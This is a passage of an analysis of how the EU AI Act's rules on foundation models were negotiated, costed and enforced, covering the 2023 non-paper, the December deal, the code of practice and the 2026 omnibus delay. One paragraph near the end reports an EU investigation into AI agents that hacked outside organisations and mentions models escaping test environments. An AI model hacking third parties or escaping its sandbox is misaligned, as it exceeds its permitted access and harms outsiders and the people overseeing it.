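The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) did try to price the Parliament's rules for models. It put the cost at between 0.07 and 1.34 per cent of the investment needed to build one. The higher percentage is for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the smallest size in the analysis:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Chips (GPUs) | €13,455,814 |
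| Other hardware | €5,766,777 |
| Staff for one year | €41,375,000 |
| Energy | €86,162 |
| Total investment before compliance | €60,683,754 |
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 |
| External evaluations | €101,162 |
| Technical documentation and quality management | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €823,662 |

The two totals add up to about €61.5 million, of which compliance is 1.34 per cent. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the investment rises to almost €2 billion but the compliance cost rises much less, so compliance falls to 0.07 per cent of the combined total.

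Some of the assumptions raise the estimated cost of compliance. Internal evaluations are assumed to need five extra full-time employees for three months on San Francisco salaries, and the estimate for external ones includes a 10 per cent chance that the model fails and needs a second evaluation. The €330,000 cost of the quality management system, which The Future Society took from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, matches the top of the CEPS range.

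Other assumptions make compliance look cheap. The Future Society set staff costs at half of OpenAI's for 2022, whatever the size of the model, and these account for two thirds of the investment in the table. Without them, compliance would come to about 4 per cent. The Future Society also counted the full purchase price of the chips, although a developer can rent them or reuse them for its next model. It priced only evaluations, documentation and quality management, leaving out other duties in Article 28b such as data governance and the summary of copyrighted training data.

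The Future Society also took a side. It recommended stricter binding requirements than those then proposed for models trained with 10²⁴ operations, and was confident that they would not hinder innovation. It called its calculations "back-of-the-envelope" and noted that no technical standards for Article 28b yet existed. But even if compliance cost several times its estimate, that would still be a small part of the budget for a model of this size.

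The analysis provides little information about smaller developers. The Future Society counted six companies with models above 10²⁴ operations, none of them European, whereas Article 28b applied to foundation models of every size. The same compliance costs would add about 40 per cent to the budget of a start-up that spent €2 million on a model. Its actual costs would probably be lower, since a simpler model needs less testing and the article required only "appropriate" levels of safety and performance. DIGITALEUROPE's complaint that the rules were disproportionate was most plausible for such companies, but nobody had published an estimate of their compliance costs when it made the complaint.

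## How far did she agree with France, Germany and Italy, and what became law?

While trade associations and think tanks argued about costs, negotiators were trying to turn the Spanish presidency's tiers into law. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) describes the draft that the presidency presented on 5 November 2023. The draft kept the outline of the October note. Providers would have to show that they complied with copyright law, and providers of the most powerful models would have to register them in the EU's public database.

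The institutions still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Parliament wanted the definition in the Act itself, while the Council wanted to leave it to the Commission, which would have 18 months from the Act's entry into force.

### The talks break down

On 10 November, the Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting on foundation models because, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate. Germany and France, supported by Italy, had turned against binding rules for these models, so the presidency could no longer offer its own tiers on the Council's behalf.

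Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that at that moment he would have given the Act "maybe 0% or 10%". A few days later he put the chance of finishing before the 2024 European elections at 50 per cent. On 15 November Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, raised the possibility of leaving foundation models out of the text and letting a future AI body and implementing acts deal with them. In remarks quoted in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, he said delegating was "not the desired scenario".

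Kohn and van Neerven attributed the change of course to pressure from national AI companies. Aleph Alpha and Mistral feared that strict rules would put them at a disadvantage against American and Chinese competitors. But Aleph Alpha did not oppose all regulation, as its support for the European AI Forum's October statement had shown.

### "Mandatory self-regulation"

France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative on 18 November in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. This was a non-paper, an informal position document that governments circulate during negotiations. They started from the principle, which Bonefeld-Dahl also defended, that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such".

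France, Germany and Italy thought that rules on general-purpose AI *systems* fitted the risk-based approach, because the risks lay in how people applied such systems. For the underlying *models*, they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

The only compulsory part of this was a model card, which every developer of a foundation model would have to make available. The card would describe how the model worked, what it could do and its limits, and would follow best practice among developers. The governments said it might include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security.

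An AI governance body could draw up guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Other companies could report breaches of a code of conduct to this body, and the body should make suspected violations public. It would impose no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly failed during an observation period to correct reported breaches of the transparency requirements, the EU could set up a system of sanctions after studying the failures and assessing the likely impact. The governments did not say how long the observation period would last.

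A good model card might have shown the maker of the medical diagnosis tool whether the developer had tested the model for gaps in what it had learned about heart attacks in women. If the card left this out, the maker could have complained and the governance body could have published the complaint, but nobody could have made the developer run the test.

The governments also opposed a "two-tier approach", so Mistral and OpenAI would have followed the same rules.

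### Where the letter agreed with the non-paper

Bonefeld-Dahl and the heads of 32 national associations published their letter five days later.

| Question | Non-paper, 18 November | Letter, 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| What should the Act regulate? | Applications, not the technology | High-risk uses, not specific technologies |
| Should the strongest models have extra duties? | No | No, because nobody can measure which they are |
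| What rules should foundation models have? | Compulsory model cards, plus codes of conduct | Transparency standards and information sharing |
| What rules should general-purpose systems have? | Some regulation, content left open | Information sharing, with companies dividing responsibilities among themselves |
| Who checks, and with what sanctions? | A governance body could check; sanctions possible later | No proposal |

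The signatories and the three governments agreed closely on the principle and on tiers, but differed more on general-purpose systems. The governments wanted to regulate these systems instead of models, while the signatories wanted light rules for both. In October, DIGITALEUROPE had objected to the Council's plan to extend high-risk requirements to all general-purpose systems. But the governments did not say what their rules on systems should contain, so the practical difference may have been small.

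DIGITALEUROPE and its co-signatories did not mention model cards or codes of conduct in their letter. Foo reported for Reuters that they backed the joint non-paper, which was a reasonable reading because it was the most prominent of the "recent moves by Member States" that they welcomed. But someone could have supported the letter and still wanted a short list of binding transparency duties, which the non-paper ruled out for the time being.

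The two texts are evidence that the association and the governments agreed, but not that they worked together. The timing might suggest that they did, and the signatories included associations from all three countries, but a technology association would have welcomed the non-paper whether or not it had helped write it.

DIGITALEUROPE's members also disagreed among themselves, which the letter did not show. *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes a 13 October paper in which Microsoft said it wanted the Act to focus "only on the most capable category of models". A few days later, Google asked negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models, which it compared to regulating the details of car production instead of running crash tests. The letter's position was much closer to Google's.

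### Criticism and defence of self-regulation

Jascha Bareis, writing on Verfassungsblog, called the three governments' plan "regulation-washing". Bareis argued that it declared lofty principles but included no external check on whether developers followed them and no sanctions if they did not. This is a little unfair, since the governments had proposed a body that could check model cards and had left room for later sanctions. But Bareis also asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement, and during the observation period the only pressure on developers to comply would have been the threat of bad publicity.

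Bareis also objected that, without duties on model providers, the costs of compliance and liability would fall on the thousands of small companies and public agencies that adapt the models. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance made a similar point about dominant providers.

AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November. In a passage that Bareis quotes, they warned that if the Act did not cover foundation models, its weakening or failure would be regarded as "a historic failure".

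Corporate Europe Observatory blamed lobbying. It counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society. It also obtained papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta had sent to member states, including a 134-page document in which Meta suggested its own wording for dozens of articles. This is good evidence of access but weaker evidence of influence, because the meeting counts do not show whose arguments persuaded anyone. Before the final talks, the group also concluded that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing requirements for foundation models, which turned out to be too pessimistic once the deal was reached in December.

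The governments defended their plan mainly on economic grounds. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, told Reuters that Europe could join "the top AI league worldwide" only if it regulated uses of AI rather than AI itself. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* quotes him and reports a second argument, that customers might trust smaller European providers less and buy from them less often if a code bound only the large, mostly American ones.

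The second argument is a fair reason to treat all providers alike, but it does not favour self-regulation, because binding rules for everyone would solve the same problem and might do more for customers' trust. The first argument depends on whether Europe could build competitive models and whether the rules would have stopped it. Mistral raised €105 million four weeks after its founding, while the Parliament was adopting Article 28b, so the prospect of regulation had at least not deterred its investors.

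### The December deal

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November, the day after the non-paper. As Kohn and van Neerven explain, it kept the tiers but weakened the duties. It also included model cards and a distinction between general-purpose models and general-purpose systems, both of which the three governments had proposed. Codes of practice would guide companies on how to comply. The text did not mention sanctions.

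The negotiators settled the question of foundation models during the first 22 hours of the final trilogue, which began on 6 December. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed". The deal did include the binding rules the Parliament had insisted on, but its structure looked more like the Spanish presidency's tiers than like Article 28b, which had no tiers.

Under the deal, all providers of general-purpose models had to keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to:

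- evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission;
- ensure cybersecurity and report on energy efficiency.

Companies that breached their obligations could face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The November proposal would have used a code of conduct instead of binding rules. Under the Act, providers must follow binding rules whether or not they sign a code of practice, and the code is one way to show that they comply.

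DIGITALEUROPE got a good part of what it wanted. For most models, the duties came close to the transparency the letter's signatories had asked for. Open-source models, for which the association had requested an exemption in October, were largely exempt unless they posed a systemic risk or their provider marketed a high-risk system. But the signatories lost on the category of "high-impact" models. They also lost on copyright, where they had wanted to rely on existing law but the Act added a duty to disclose training content.

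Bonefeld-Dahl complained that regulating foundation models had turned the Act's approach "on its head". That complaint fits the rules on systemic risk much better than the rules for ordinary models, which mostly ensure that companies building on a model get the information they need. Her association had always supported giving them that information.

### The code of practice and the first enforcement

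Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security is for those whose models pose systemic risk. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, which serves much of the purpose that the three governments had intended for model cards.

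The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code. They include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two companies whose interests did much to delay the talks in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and must show by other means that it meets the remaining duties. Meta is not on the list. The Act binds companies whether or not they sign, so the European companies' signatures do not prove that the rules place little burden on them.

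The duties for models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes how its AI Office used that year to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with the developers of the most advanced models. In a sense, the three governments got their initial period without sanctions, but the Act fixed the end of this period in advance, whereas sanctions under the non-paper would have needed a further decision.

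Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, impose fines, and have a model withdrawn from the market. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts on 2 August 2027.

The Office first used these powers on 24 August, with formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA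 de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. If it does not, the rules on models would have a gap where the rules on uses are weakest.

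### The rules on high-risk uses are postponed

Most of the rules on high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone them through the AI omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act.

DIGITALEUROPE began campaigning to simplify the Act in early 2025, according to its position paper *AI omnibus* (16 February 2026), which builds on recommendations from June 2025. The association supported the delay because technical standards would not be ready and several countries had not yet set up their enforcement authorities. But it wanted legislators to adopt the delay separately and quickly, then take their time over deeper reforms.

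Bonefeld-Dahl made the same case in a press release that day, DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Act delay is not enough* (2026). She wanted politicians to discuss whether the Act in its current form would "strengthen or constrain our economy". She said rushing the omnibus through would "freeze unresolved problems for years".

She did not mention foundation models there, or in her own article two weeks earlier, *Europe's problem is not tech innovation, it is scalability* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). In the article, she wrote that sectoral and product regulation had covered risk "for decades", and that the EU should build new digital rules into that regulation. Her three main requests concerned industrial data, cloud contracts and the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. She put Europe's regulatory burden at €500 billion a year, which her association had calculated by taking an estimate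 of €150 billion for 2014 and assuming growth of 12 per cent every year since.

The association's February paper did not ask for the repeal of the rules on models either, but two of its requests would have affected how the EU enforces them. The association wanted to remove the Commission's power to demand a model's source code, because it considered this power a risk to security and intellectual property. It also wanted the AI Office to become fully independent of the Commission, because the same office drafts guidance, investigates companies and imposes sanctions.

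Most of the paper dealt with high-risk systems. The association wanted to end their registration in EU and national databases, replace the assessment of their effects on fundamental rights with one under data protection law, and apply the Act's requirements to regulated products through existing sector laws. Bonefeld-Dahl presented rules on uses of AI as the sound core of the Act in 2023, but by 2026 her association's main complaints were about those rules.

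The legislators kept the package whole. The Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Some groups thought it did not simplify enough, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". The Council approved it on 29 June.

The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). DIGITALEUROPE had asked for these deadlines in February. They also come close to the transition period of at least 48 months that the association had wanted in October 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so companies have 40 months from then for the first group of systems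 and 48 for the second.

On other points, the association had mixed success. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the omnibus exempted machinery from direct application of the Act. For medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission can limit the Act where sectoral law already has similar requirements. This partly provides the alignment with product law that the signatories of the 2023 letter had requested. The association had also wanted a 12-month grace period for labelling AI-generated content, but the legislators shortened the proposed six months to three.

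The rules on models thus went ahead while the main rules on uses were delayed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had pointed out before the vote that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over models. One likely reason for the different timetables is that model providers could follow the code of practice in the absence of technical standards, while makers of high-risk systems had no equivalent.

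The order is the reverse of the priorities Bonefeld-Dahl defended in 2023, but she can hardly count the delay as a defeat, since she asked for it. Some rules on uses already apply. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and since August 2026 chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

The customer service chatbot from the earlier example must therefore already meet its main duty under the Act. The developer of the language model must document the model and can be fined. The maker of the medical diagnosis tool must still comply with medical device law, but the Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to the tool until August 2028 at the earliest.
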